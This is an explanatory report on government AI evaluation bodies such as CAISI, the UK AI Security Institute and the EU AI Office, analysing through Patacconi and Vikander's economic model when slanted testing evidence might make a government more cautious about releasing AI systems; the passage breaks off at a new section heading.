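# How Independent Government AI Evaluation Bodies Should Be: Models of Strategic Information-Gathering

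## AI evaluation bodies and the meanings of independence

An AI evaluation body is a public agency that tests AI systems and reports what it finds to a government. Governments began to create such bodies in 2023. The British one, then called the AI Safety Institute, argued in its founding document that developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and that only governments could test for dangers to national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A government with its own testers need not rely on a company's claims about what its product can do. But it needs the testers' reports to match their results, and politicians who want a system released, or the companies that built it, may prefer reports that don't. The usual advice is to insulate the testers from both groups. In a small body of theoretical work, however, economists have found conditions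 under which complete insulation is not best for the public, because some slant in the evidence leaves the public better off.

Four parties matter here. The evaluation body tests AI systems and reports to the government, which then chooses a policy, such as allowing or restricting a release. The developer builds the system and controls who may examine it before release. The public lives with the consequences and can protest. All four appear in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, a 10 Downing Street press release from the end of November 2026. The UK's evaluation body had briefed the Prime Minister on the growing risks of advanced AI. He asked it to publish its letter, and he pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their own research.

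### What the bodies do and what they can compel

The American body started as the US AI Safety Institute. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "CAISI" here refers to the body under either name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, assesses foreign models and helps to write voluntary standards.

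Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, as the AI policy publication Transformer points out in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. An executive order of 2 June 2026 did not change this. The order sets up a framework in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before other trusted partners get them, and according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November would make reviews compulsory but would assign them to the National Security Agency (NSA) rather than CAISI.

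Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, says its mission is to equip governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced ...". It tests models before their release and researches safeguards. In July 2026 the government broke up the department that housed AISI and moved it to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They also credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, so companies have voluntarily given it considerable access so far.

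The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), tests models and enforces the duties that the EU's AI Act of 2024 places on developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, including its source code. It can also tell a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026, and neither the American nor the British body has similar ones.

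### Channels of influence

There are at least six ways to influence what an evaluation body reports. The crudest is to falsify a result, but most of them work long before a result exists.

- Governments appoint and remove the people in charge. The White House removed CAISI's new director four days into his tenure in April 2026, Transformer reports. Appointments can also bring a body very close to its reader: until the end of September 2026 one person, Jade Leung, was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) shows.
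- Governments set the budget. CAISI's allocation of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Transformer counts a loan as well and puts the gap at almost six to one. A small budget doesn't slant any particular finding, but it limits how many there are.
- The mandate determines what the body looks for. NIST's list of CAISI's tasks includes a search for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour in the systems of foreign adversaries. It has no matching item for American systems. The same list tells the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is an odd errand for a tester.
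- Somebody chooses the tests. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released a set of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed in partnership with CAISI, and its head of policy told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that it gave the government another tool for assessing risk. A private firm may well write better questions than a small agency could. It also gains some say over what counts as a dangerous answer.
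- Developers control access to unreleased models wherever the law does not. New York State launched its own testing programme in November 2026, and Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that it can study only what companies disclose publicly.
- Somebody decides what to publish. The US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, while the British Prime Minister asked AISI to publish its letter. In both cases a politician made the choice.

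### Independence from whom, and at which stage

Politicians and developers can each threaten an evaluator's independence, and protection against one may do nothing about the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's tests of frontier models. These centres take no money from the developers, so they have no stake in whether a given model passes, but they depend on government contracts. The companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Such an auditor may be independent of politicians, but the company it examines chooses and pays it.

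Companies can also influence an evaluation body through the officials it answers to. When officials asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, critics described by ABC News worried that the executive might politicise the centre's decisions and that its findings might be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry.

A body may also be independent at one stage of an evaluation and not at another. The stages are designing the test and setting the pass mark, running the test, reporting the result to the government, and deciding whether the public sees it. If a ministry sets a lenient pass mark and leaves everything else to scientists of perfect integrity, their reports will be honest, but they will still pass many dangerous systems. If the scientists design a demanding test and run it well, an official may still change the result before it reaches the minister.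 This is tampering, which means reporting a test result other than the one obtained. If the minister receives the true result but keeps it secret, the government knows what it should and only the public is uninformed. Rules that prevent one of these problems do little to prevent the other two.

The June executive order gives two of these jobs to the Director of the NSA, who sets the classified standard and determines which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider has both the expertise and the position to catch errors.

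Independence in all these senses is separate from the authority to decide. A central bank sets interest rates itself, but an evaluation body can be fully independent with no power beyond giving advice. The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of the three, yet it is part of a political executive. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, looks for gaps in Britain's safeguards and would keep evaluation separate from decision-making. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would determine what risks society should accept; AISI would supply technical evidence; and a new regulator, distinct from AISI, would enforce the requirements and could delay or prohibit a deployment.

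In the formal models, independence has the narrower meaning of a commitment that nobody will manipulate the evidence. Real institutions can only approximate this commitment, through fixed terms, protected budgets, rights of access and duties to publish. These safeguards make manipulation harder or more visible but cannot rule it out.

### How a reader discounts a slanted source

A conflict of interest arises when someone whose judgement others rely on stands to gain from a particular answer. It need not involve money or bad faith. Transformer notes that the Commerce Department's mission of creating the conditions for economic growth could conflict with CAISI's priority of ensuring safety. A reader who knows about such a conflict can adjust for it with simple arithmetic.

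If a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a test gives the right answer 80% of the time in either case, then out of 1,000 such systems, 400 of the 500 safe ones pass and 100 of the 500 unsafe ones pass by mistake. An honest body therefore reports 500 passes, 400 of them for safe systems, and a reader who sees a pass should put the probability of safety at 0.80. By the same calculation, a failure lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.20.

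Suppose the body now turns a quarter of its failing results into passes. In the models, this probability is the agency's bias, *q*, so here *q* = 0.25. Of the 100 safe systems that failed, 25 now pass, which brings the safe passes to 425. Of the 400 unsafe systems that failed, 100 now pass, which brings the unsafe passes to 200. The probability that a passing system is safe is now only 425/625, or 0.68. In general, with even odds at the start and a test of accuracy *a*, the probability that a system is safe after a pass is (*a* + *q*(1 − *a*)) / (1 + *q*).

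A reported failure is as informative as it would be if the body concealed nothing. The body conceals some failures but never invents any, so the 375 it reports are a random sample of the original 500, and one in five still comes from a safe system.

| Agency bias (*q*) | Share of systems that pass | Belief in safety after a pass | Belief in safety after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
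| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | no failures reported |

In the bottom row, the body passes everything, so the reader's belief does not change. In the rows above, the slant makes good news more common but less convincing, while bad news becomes rarer without losing its force as evidence. To discount good news correctly, the reader must know *q* or have a fair estimate of it. A reader who mistakes the slanted body for an honest one will put the probability at 0.80 when it should be 0.68.

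### The usual case for full insulation

In these models, a slant does harm if it lowers welfare, which is the public's expected gain or loss from the policy the government ends up choosing. Suppose that releasing a safe system is worth 1 to the public, releasing an unsafe one is worth −3, and holding a system back is worth 0. Release then raises expected welfare only if the probability that the system is safe is above 0.75.

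Without a test, the government releases nothing. With an honest test, it releases the systems that pass, and each release has an expected value of 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20. Half of all systems pass, so the test is worth 0.10 per system examined. With *q* = 0.25, a pass raises the government's belief that a system is safe only to 0.68, below the 0.75 needed for release. A government that knows about the slant therefore releases nothing, and the test becomes worthless. Developers of safe systems also lose, because they can no longer show that their systems are safe. A government that doesn't know about the slant releases everything that passes and loses an expected 0.175 per system examined, compared with zero if there were no evaluation body.

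The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Anyone with an honest report can produce the slanted one by tossing two coins whenever the result is a failure and calling it a pass if both come up heads. The reader of honest evidence can therefore do everything the reader of slanted evidence can do, and more. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that more informative evidence never makes a rational person's decisions worse, judged by that person's own beliefs and goals.

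Practical considerations mostly favour independence too. Transformer argues that writing CAISI's role into law would help shield it from political influence, and that the stability might attract more talent. A common objection is that a well-insulated body may be ignored. Some people in the ABC News story think that moving CAISI's officials closer to the President could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. This is a reason to worry about the body's influence, but it doesn't weaken the claim that honest evidence is better evidence.

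Blackwell's result, though, concerns someone who decides on her own behalf, whereas a government reading an evaluation report decides on behalf of the public. A government may gain from a release in ways that the public does not, such as through a grateful industry or a success to announce before an election. It may then want to go ahead at a probability of safety that the public would think too low. When their interests differ in this way, can honest evidence lead a government to make worse decisions for the public than slanted evidence would?

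## How slanted evidence can make a government more cautious

In *A model of public opinion management* (2014, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2015), Patacconi and Vikander argue that slanted evidence can make a government more cautious. They describe a government that is keener on a policy than the public is and gets its evidence from an agency it controls. Because the government knows that the agency exaggerates good news, it doesn't act on reports that are only half good. It would have acted on a half-good report from an honest agency.

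Their examples are an intelligence report on whether to go to war and an environmental assessment of a new nuclear power plant. They don't discuss AI, but a government that must decide whether a developer may release a system, using a public tester's report, is in a similar position. Here, "going ahead" means allowing a release.

### The government, the agency and the public

The model has four stages.

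1. The government sets the agency's bias, *q*, for instance through the people it appoints. If the agency is independent, *q* is zero.
2. The agency reports two findings, each of them favourable or unfavourable to the policy.
3. The government goes ahead or keeps the status quo. If it goes ahead, the public either accepts the decision or protests.
4. The government and the public collect their gains and losses.

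The public sees both the report and the agency's bias, which Patacconi and Vikander call transparency. If the public saw neither, the government would have no reason to slant anything. Patacconi and Vikander think of *q* as the type of person who works at the agency, so it is hard to change once the findings start to come in. Malis's *Foreign Policy Appointments* models a related choice, in which a leader picks an appointee knowing that the choice will affect both the advice he gets in a crisis and how voters judge him.

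At the start, the policy is equally likely to be good or bad for the public. Each honest finding is correct with probability θ, the precision of the test, and the two findings are independent. With θ = 0.8, two favourable findings raise the probability that a system is safe from 0.50 to 0.94. Two unfavourable findings lower it to 0.06, and one of each leaves it at 0.50. The agency's bias affects each finding separately, as in the single-test example above. Patacconi and Vikander use two findings because they need the evidence to be mixed some of the time.

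The public loses *Ca* if the government goes ahead with a bad policy and *Cn* if it holds back a good one. The scale is arbitrary, so the two losses are set to add up to 1. Suppose *Ca* is 0.6 and *Cn* is 0.4, which makes releasing an unsafe system one and a half times as bad as holding back a safe one.

The government bears these losses too, because it cares about its legacy. It also receives a private benefit, *B*, whenever the policy goes into effect. The US government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 suggests what *B* might include. On 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over national security risks, and it withdrew the order by the end of the month (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Commerce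 Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to approve Fable and to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". If that leadership makes everybody better off, it already counts among the public's gains. *B* covers only what the public doesn't share, such as the credit a minister can claim for it. The episode doesn't illustrate the rest of the model very well, since CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the outcome, according to Transformer.

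Protest reduces the public's payoff by *c* and blocks the policy with probability *p*. It reduces the government's payoff by *L* whether or not the policy is blocked. In Quebec in 2012, months of student protests over a planned rise in tuition fees cost the provincial government an estimated $26 million in extra policing. The government then lost office and the plan was abandoned. Patacconi and Vikander use the case to show that *p* and *L* can both be well above zero.

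### When the public protests and when the government defies it

Let σ be the probability that the policy is good, given the report. If the public accepts the policy, it expects to lose *Ca*(1 − σ). If it protests, it pays *c*, and with probability *p* it exchanges that expected loss for the loss from holding back, *Cn*σ. It therefore gains from protesting when *p*[*Ca*(1 − σ) − *Cn*σ] is greater than *c*. Because *Ca* and *Cn* add up to 1, this simplifies to:

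*Ca* − σ > *c*/*p*

If protest is free (*c* = 0), the public protests whenever σ is below *Ca*, which is 0.60 here. It therefore accepts a release after two honest favourable findings (σ = 0.94) but protests against one after a mixed report (σ = 0.50).

A government that expects a protest makes a similar calculation. If it holds the system back, it expects to lose *Cn*σ. If it goes ahead, it pays *L* for certain, and with probability 1 − *p* the policy survives, in which case the government bears the expected loss *Ca*(1 − σ) and collects *B*. Going ahead is at least as good as holding back when (1 − *p*)(σ − *Ca* + *B*) is no less than *L*, or:

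σ ≥ *Ca* − *B* + *E*, where *E* = *L*/(1 − *p*)

*E* is the strength of public pressure. It is larger than *L* because the protest harms the government every time, but the government gets its policy only when the protest fails.

Now let *B* be 0.15 and *E* be 0.049, with *p* close to zero, so that protests embarrass the government but almost never stop a release. If nobody protested, the government would release a system once the probability of safety reached 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. When it expects a protest, the threshold rises to 0.45 + 0.049 = 0.499. An honest mixed report leaves the probability at 0.50, just above that, so the government goes ahead and the public protests.

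Patacconi and Vikander assume that the government and the public would agree if honest evidence were clear. Both want the policy after two favourable findings, and neither wants it after two unfavourable ones. They disagree only when the findings are mixed. Patacconi and Vikander use "discipline" to mean that the government does what the public wants and goes ahead only when both findings are favourable.

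### How a slant devalues a mixed report

Suppose the agency turns about 6% of its unfavourable findings into favourable ones (*q* = 0.0602). The table below shows the results for 10,000 systems, half of them safe.

| Report | Number from an honest agency | Probability of safety | Number from the slanted agency | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two favourable findings | 3,400 | 0.94 | 3,605 | 0.91 |
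| Mixed | 3,200 | 0.50 | 3,392 | 0.45 |
| Two unfavourable findings | 3,400 | 0.06 | 3,003 | 0.06 |

The middle row matters most. The unfavourable finding in a mixed report must be genuine, because the agency never invents one. The favourable finding may be a fake. Of the 3,392 mixed reports, 384 started out as two unfavourable findings, and 362 of those 384 concern unsafe systems. They pull the probability of safety down to:

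(θ(1 − θ) + *q*(1 − θ)²) / (2θ(1 − θ) + *q*(θ² + (1 − θ)²))

With no bias this is one half, and it falls as *q* rises. At *q* = 0.0602 it is 0.45, below the 0.499 that the government needs before it will face a protest. The government therefore holds back after a mixed report, although it would have gone ahead after the same report from an unbiased agency. Patacconi and Vikander call this the moderating effect of bias.

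The threshold in this example is so close to 0.50 that a bias of about 0.1% would change the decision. Two favourable findings still satisfy the government and the public, because the resulting probability of 0.91 is far above both thresholds.

The slant also does harm, because the agency now gives a wholly favourable report to 205 more systems, 108 of which are unsafe. The government releases them and nobody protests. Whether the public is better off overall depends on how these releases compare with the mixed cases in which the government now holds back.

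Other economists had already found that bias can be useful, though for different reasons. Patacconi and Vikander compare their result with two models of news media that lean towards the government. In one, by Ashworth and Shotts (2010), criticism from a normally friendly outlet is strong evidence of a mistake, so the government has less reason to pander to voters. In the other, by Warren (2012), journalists who expect to find good news about a well-behaved government investigate harder if their outlet favours such news. In both models, journalists check a decision after the government has made it, whereas an evaluation body reports beforehand, so its bias can affect the decision directly.

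### Why a government would spoil its own evidence

Blackwell's theorem implies that a government would never want worse evidence if it were the only reader. In this model, the public reads the same report and uses it to decide whether to protest. A government that intends to hold back after mixed reports can gain by making fewer reports look mixed.

Each time the agency turns a mixed report into a wholly favourable one, the government can release the system without a protest, which is worth *B* − *Ca* + ½ to it, or 0.05 in the example. But the agency may also turn two unfavourable findings into two favourable ones. The government sees only the altered report, so it then releases a system that is almost certainly unsafe and loses *Ca* − *B* − σ₋, where σ₋ is the probability of safety after two unfavourable findings. With σ₋ at 0.06, the loss is 0.39.

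The mistake is about eight times as large as the gain, but at low levels of bias it is much rarer. The agency needs to alter only one finding to disguise a mixed report, and it must alter two to disguise a clear warning. The gain therefore grows in proportion to *q* and the loss in proportion to *q*², so a little slant always pays. The best amount for a government that holds back after mixed reports is:

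*q*\* = (*R*/*V*) × (*B* − *Ca* + ½) / (*Ca* − *B* − σ₋)

*R* is the probability that two honest findings disagree, 2θ(1 − θ), and *V* is the probability that they agree, θ² + (1 − θ)². When θ = 0.8, *R* is 0.32, *V* is 0.68, and *q*\* is 0.0602. Over 10,000 systems, the slant disguises about 192 mixed reports, which raises the government's total payoff by 9.6, and about 12 clear warnings, which lowers it by 4.8.

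The best bias rises quickly with the private benefit *B*, from about 2% when *B* is 0.12 to 14% when *B* is 0.20 and 39% when *B* is 0.30. Public pressure doesn't enter the formula, because a government that holds back after every mixed report never faces a protest.

At *q*\*, a mixed report leaves the probability of safety at exactly *Ca* − *B*, or 0.45 here. This follows from the formula for any values of *B* and θ. As long as the government would like to act on the mixed reports that remain, it gains by having the agency disguise a few more of them. It stops gaining when so many of the remaining ones are concealed warnings that it no longer wants to act on them, even if nobody would protest. Any public pressure then raises its threshold above 0.45. The bias that suits this government best is therefore always large enough to make it cautious about mixed reports.

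The threat of protest limits how far the government slants the evidence. If *q* went above about 0.71 in the example, the probability of safety after two favourable findings would drop below 0.60 and the public would protest against every release. No government would choose such a bias, because it would weaken its evidence without persuading anyone. The public could stop the slanting entirely if it could commit to punishing every release with a loss equal to *B*, because the government would then want exactly what the public wants. But the government knows that after two favourable findings the public would be happy with the release and have no reason to carry out the punishment.

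### Which governments choose a slant

Patacconi and Vikander's Proposition 1 sets out what happens for every combination of private benefit and public pressure, as long as *B* is not so large that the government would push its bias up to the public's limit. These four combinations cover the main possibilities, again with *p* near zero:

| Private benefit (*B*) | Public pressure (*E*) | Bias the government chooses | Its decision after a mixed report | Its decision if the agency were honest |
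|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | any | 0 | holds back | holds back |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | holds back | holds back |
| 0.15 | 0.049 | 0.06 | holds back | goes ahead |
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0 | goes ahead | goes ahead |

When *B* is at most *Ca* − ½ (0.10 in the example), the government doesn't want to act on mixed evidence even if nobody would protest, so it agrees with the public and leaves the agency alone.

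When *B* is above 0.10 and public pressure is strong, the government would like to act on mixed evidence but doesn't dare. With *B* at 0.15, this is true whenever *E* is above 0.05. The government would hold back even after an honest mixed report, so the slant doesn't make it more cautious. It still chooses the slant because the public can hurt it, which gives it a reason to influence what the public believes.

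The surprising result occurs only when pressure is weaker, with *E* at or below *B* − *Ca* + ½ (0.05 here). The government is then willing to defy the public after an honest mixed report. It can either keep the agency honest and go ahead on mixed reports despite protests, or slant the evidence and hold back whenever a report still comes out mixed.

The choice is close when *E* is 0.049. Compared with keeping the agency honest and holding back, defiance gains the government 0.05 − 0.049 = 0.001 on each mixed report, or 3.2 in total over the 3,200 mixed reports from 10,000 systems. Slanting the evidence gains it 4.8 (9.6 − 4.8, from the calculation above), so it prefers to slant the evidence and be more cautious. If *E* were only 0.03, defiance would gain it 0.02 on each mixed report, or 64 in total, and it would keep the agency honest and ignore the protesters.

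When protests rarely succeed, the government can't do better still by both slanting the evidence and defying the public. A government that acts on mixed reports can be misled by a single fake finding, which turns a clear warning into a mixed report. In the example, the first small amount of slant would increase such a government's losses from bad releases by about nineteen times as much as it would reduce its losses from protests. Patacconi and Vikander prove that a defiant government chooses no slant if protests succeed no more than half the time. If protests succeed more often, it may choose some slant, but always less than *q*\*.

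In this example, the slant changes the government's behaviour only within a narrow range of public pressure, from about 0.0485 to 0.05 under the paper's formulas. A stronger private benefit widens the range. With *B* at 0.30, it runs from about 0.16 to 0.20, although the government then has the agency falsify 39% of its unfavourable findings. The range also widens when protesters are better at blocking policies. With *B* at 0.15 and protests that succeed half the time, the lower end falls to 0.047, and it approaches zero as *p* approaches 1. A government gains little by defying protesters who nearly always win, so it would rather slant the evidence and avoid a confrontation.

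Some of the model's simplifications matter less. Patacconi and Vikander say the analysis would be qualitatively the same if good and bad policies were not equally likely at the start. They also report that their main results hold if the public can choose how hard to protest, as long as each increase in intensity burdens the public more than the last. They are less sure about a newly elected government whose private benefit the public doesn't know, because it might use its choice of policy, or even of agency head, to signal what it wants. They expect the moderating effect to remain in that case but haven't shown that it does.

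### The premises of the argument

Without the algebra, the argument for the moderating effect runs as follows.

1. The government prefers release. It would go ahead after an honest mixed report, although the public would want it to hold back.
2. It knows that the agency slants its findings towards release.
3. It discounts favourable findings by the right amount, as a rational reader would.
4. It cannot see the genuine findings, only the agency's report.

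A mixed report from the slanted agency therefore persuades the government less than the same report from an honest agency would. If the difference leaves the government's belief below its threshold for going ahead, it holds back when it would otherwise have gone ahead.

Without premise 1, the government has no excess enthusiasm to restrain. A government that agrees with the public already holds back after a mixed report. If a government were more timid than the public, a slant towards release would make it even more timid and move it further from what the public wants. Patacconi and Vikander exclude this possibility by assuming that *B* is never negative, but a minister would be too timid in this way if she feared blame for an accident more than she valued credit for a success.

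Premise 2 holds automatically in the model because the government sets the bias itself. In practice, the slant may come from somewhere else, such as a developer who influences the choice of tests or a manager at the agency who softens bad news before it reaches ministers. A government that doesn't know about the slant reads every mixed report as if it were honest. With the numbers above, it would go ahead with 6,997 systems out of 10,000, compared with 6,600 if the agency were honest, and 373 of the extra 397 would be unsafe. A hidden slant therefore makes the government less cautious, so the argument can't be used to defend influence that ministers are unaware of.

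A government might also know about the slant but fail to allow for it, which would violate premise 3. An official may know that a report is too optimistic and still find it persuasive. How accurate the discount must be depends on how close the government is to its threshold. In the worked example, a government that estimated the bias at only 0.2%, when it was really 6%, would still hold back. With public pressure of 0.02, it would hold back only if it estimated the bias at 3.4% or more. Algebra can't establish premise 3, because it is a claim about how people read sources they know to be slanted.

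Premise 4 may be the hardest to satisfy. If a minister can phone the scientists and ask what they really found, she learns that the findings were mixed, puts the probability of safety at 0.50 and goes ahead. The published report then influences only the public, and the slant no longer makes her cautious. Slanting the report also becomes less risky for her, because she can no longer mistake two unfavourable findings for two favourable ones. The risk of that mistake had kept *q* down to 6%. In the model, the government honestly publishes the report it receives. The findings are falsified before the report reaches it, so the government doesn't know the true findings either.

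Real governments sometimes lose information in this way. *On the (Mis-)Use of Information for Public Debate* (Patacconi and Vikander, 2013), an earlier version of the article, gives the example of Curve Ball, an Iraqi informant whose invented stories about mobile biological weapons became central to the American intelligence case before the 2003 invasion. Officials suppressed doubts about him, and the paper suggests that the relevant information never reached policymakers, which supports premise 4. But when a CIA agent who had interviewed Curve Ball raised concerns, a senior colleague replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". If he was right, the model doesn't describe that government. In the model, two honest unfavourable findings are enough to stop the government, and slanted evidence can make it more cautious only because its decision depends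 on the evidence.

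## When the added caution is worth the lost information

A slanted agency leaves the public better off if the losses it prevents after mixed reports are greater than those it causes through false favourable reports. Patacconi and Vikander work out when this happens by comparing the public's expected loss under a slanted agency and an honest one. In the running example, the public loses 0.6 from each unsafe release and 0.4 from each safe system held back.

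The table below keeps the private benefit (*B*) at 0.15 and public pressure (*E*) at 0.049, and assumes that protesting itself doesn't lower the public's payoff and almost never succeeds. These totals, and the later ones for other values, aren't in the article but were calculated for this report from the payoff formulas in its first appendix.

| Arrangement | Unsafe systems released, per 10,000 | Safe systems held back, per 10,000 | Public's total loss |
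|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agency; government goes ahead on mixed reports | 1,800 | 200 | 1,160 |
| Slanted agency (*q* = 0.06); government holds back on mixed reports | 308 | 1,703 | 866 |
| Honest agency; government holds back on mixed reports | 200 | 1,800 | 840 |

The expected loss per system is therefore about 0.116 in the first row, 0.087 in the second and 0.084 in the third. The public would prefer the third arrangement, but it isn't achievable at these values. If the agency is independent, the government defies the protesters and the loss is that of the first row. A government that controls the agency chooses a 6% slant, which lowers the loss to that of the second row and removes more than nine-tenths of the avoidable loss.

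The gain to the public per system, compared with an honest agency and a defiant government, is:

(1 − *q*)*R*(*Ca* − ½) − ½*q*²*V*(*Ca* − σ₋)

As before, *R* is the probability that two honest findings disagree, *V* is the probability that they agree, and σ₋ is the probability of safety after two unfavourable findings. The first term covers the mixed reports that the agency leaves alone, about 3,008 in 10,000. The public gains 0.1 each time the government holds back after one. The second term covers the dozen or so clear warnings that the agency turns into wholly favourable reports, and the public loses 0.54 on each. The gain is about 301 − 7 = 294. The formula leaves out mixed reports that the agency disguises as favourable, because a defiant government would have released those systems anyway.

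The public is better off despite the agency's bias as long as the agency falsifies fewer than about 34% of its unfavourable findings and the government actually holds back when reports are mixed.

### One defect offsetting another

Honest evidence does badly here because the government wants releases the public doesn't want. That is one defect, and the slant is a second that partly offsets it. Patacconi and Vikander call their result an application of the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. Under this theory, when some obstacle rules out the ideal outcome, removing one of several defects may make people worse off and, as *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* points out, adding one may make them better off.

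Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, describes an economy with three equally important goods, where the government can't remove a 100% tax on the first. If it also taxes the second at any rate up to 61%, abolishing that second tax makes people worse off, though they would be better off with no taxes at all than with both. The theorem comes from the study of markets, but *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the mathematics from its economic interpretation and argues that it applies in many other fields.

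In theory, the added caution can be worth the lost information, and Patacconi and Vikander's Proposition 2 shows that in this model there are always cases where it is. For any cost of errors and test precision that the model allows, some combinations of *B* and *E* leave the public worse off with an independent agency. These combinations all lie in the range of public pressure where the government is cautious only because the evidence is slanted, which ends at *E* = *B* − *Ca* + ½. *B* must also be below a ceiling, above which the government slants the evidence too much for the added caution to make up for the lost information.

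### How narrow the range is

When protests almost never succeed, the lower limit on *E* is (1 − *q*\*/2) times the upper limit, where *q*\* is the government's preferred bias. If that bias is 6%, the gap between the limits is therefore only 3% of the upper limit. In the table below, the comparable loss with an honest agency and a defiant government is always 1,160.

| Private benefit (*B*) | Bias the government chooses | Pressure (*E*) at which the public gains from the slant | Public's loss per 10,000 systems with the slanted agency |
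|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2% | 0.0198 to 0.0200 | 848 |
| 0.15 | 6% | 0.0485 to 0.0500 | 866 |
| 0.20 | 14% | 0.093 to 0.100 | 919 |
| 0.25 | 24% | 0.132 to 0.150 | 1,026 |
| 0.30 | 39% | none | 1,245 |

The public gains less from the slant as the range widens. When *B* passes about 0.285, the government falsifies so much that its caution no longer makes up for the bad evidence. A more precise test also narrows the range. It produces fewer mixed reports, so the government has less reason to slant it. With *B* at 0.15, the range starts at about 0.047 if each finding is correct 70% of the time and at 0.049 if 90% of the time, and it ends at 0.050 in both cases.

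Below the range, the agency is honest anyway, so formal independence would change nothing. Above it, the slant only adds false favourable reports, and independence saves the public 26 per 10,000 systems when *B* is 0.15 and 186 when *B* is 0.25. Patacconi and Vikander therefore conclude that independence clearly benefits the public in mature democracies, where public pressure is strong. They think a lack of independence may sometimes be better in less mature democracies, where governments care about public opinion but don't fully respond to it.

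That division between countries is a little too simple, because *E* has to be large compared with what the government stands to gain from the particular decision. A government that would never risk an unpopular war might still defy public opinion on a technical matter that few voters follow.

When *B* is high and nobody can make the agency independent, the model implies that the public may do better with less influence, as Patacconi and Vikander mention in a footnote. With *B* at 0.30 and *E* above about 0.16, the government slants the evidence heavily and the public loses 1,245. If *E* were lower, the government would keep the evidence honest and defy the public, which would lose only 1,160.

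The range is so narrow because the government chooses the bias for its own benefit, and any benefit to the public is incidental. When *E* is 0.049, a bias just above 0.1% would be enough to make the government cautious and would leave the public's loss at about 840, but the government chooses 6%. When *E* is 0.03, a bias of about 2.3% would make the government cautious and cut the public's loss from 1,160 to 848, but the government prefers honest evidence at that level of pressure. A small bias would help the public at any level of pressure below 0.05. The government chooses a bias only when the pressure is close to 0.05, and that bias is far larger than the public needs.

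### Choosing without knowing the government

Someone deciding whether to make an agency independent will rarely know *B* and *E* precisely. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that policymakers should follow the rule that would be right in an ideal world if they don't know in which direction the second-best setting departs from it. On his assumptions, departing from the rule without knowing the direction does more harm than good on average. His argument would favour honest evidence as the default.

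Lipsey rejects Ng's argument, which starts from an ideal economy with one new defect. No real policymaker faces such an economy. In an economy that already has many defects, the same reasoning supports leaving every policy as it is, good or bad. Even that conclusion depends on Ng's assumption that the harm from a departure grows faster the further it goes. Lipsey argues that this can't hold for the economy as a whole, since a large enough tax on peanuts would then reduce everyone's welfare to zero. Without the assumption, he finds no general presumption in favor of any policy.

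A case for independence therefore has to rest on what people know about the government in question, but they don't need to know much. Suppose that *B* is 0.15 and that *E* is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. If the maximum is above about 0.067, independence is better for the public on average. The slant helps the public a lot when *E* is within the range where it works, but that range is tiny, and the small losses above it soon add up to more than the gain. With *B* at 0.25, the threshold for the maximum rises to about 0.163. To prefer a slanted agency, one would need good reason to think that public pressure was almost, but not quite, strong enough to restrain the government.

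*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* criticizes second-best theory for filling "imaginary economic boxes". That seems too harsh for Proposition 2, which states the conditions a government must meet for it to apply, though it gives no reason to expect that many governments meet them.

### When unsafe releases cost more

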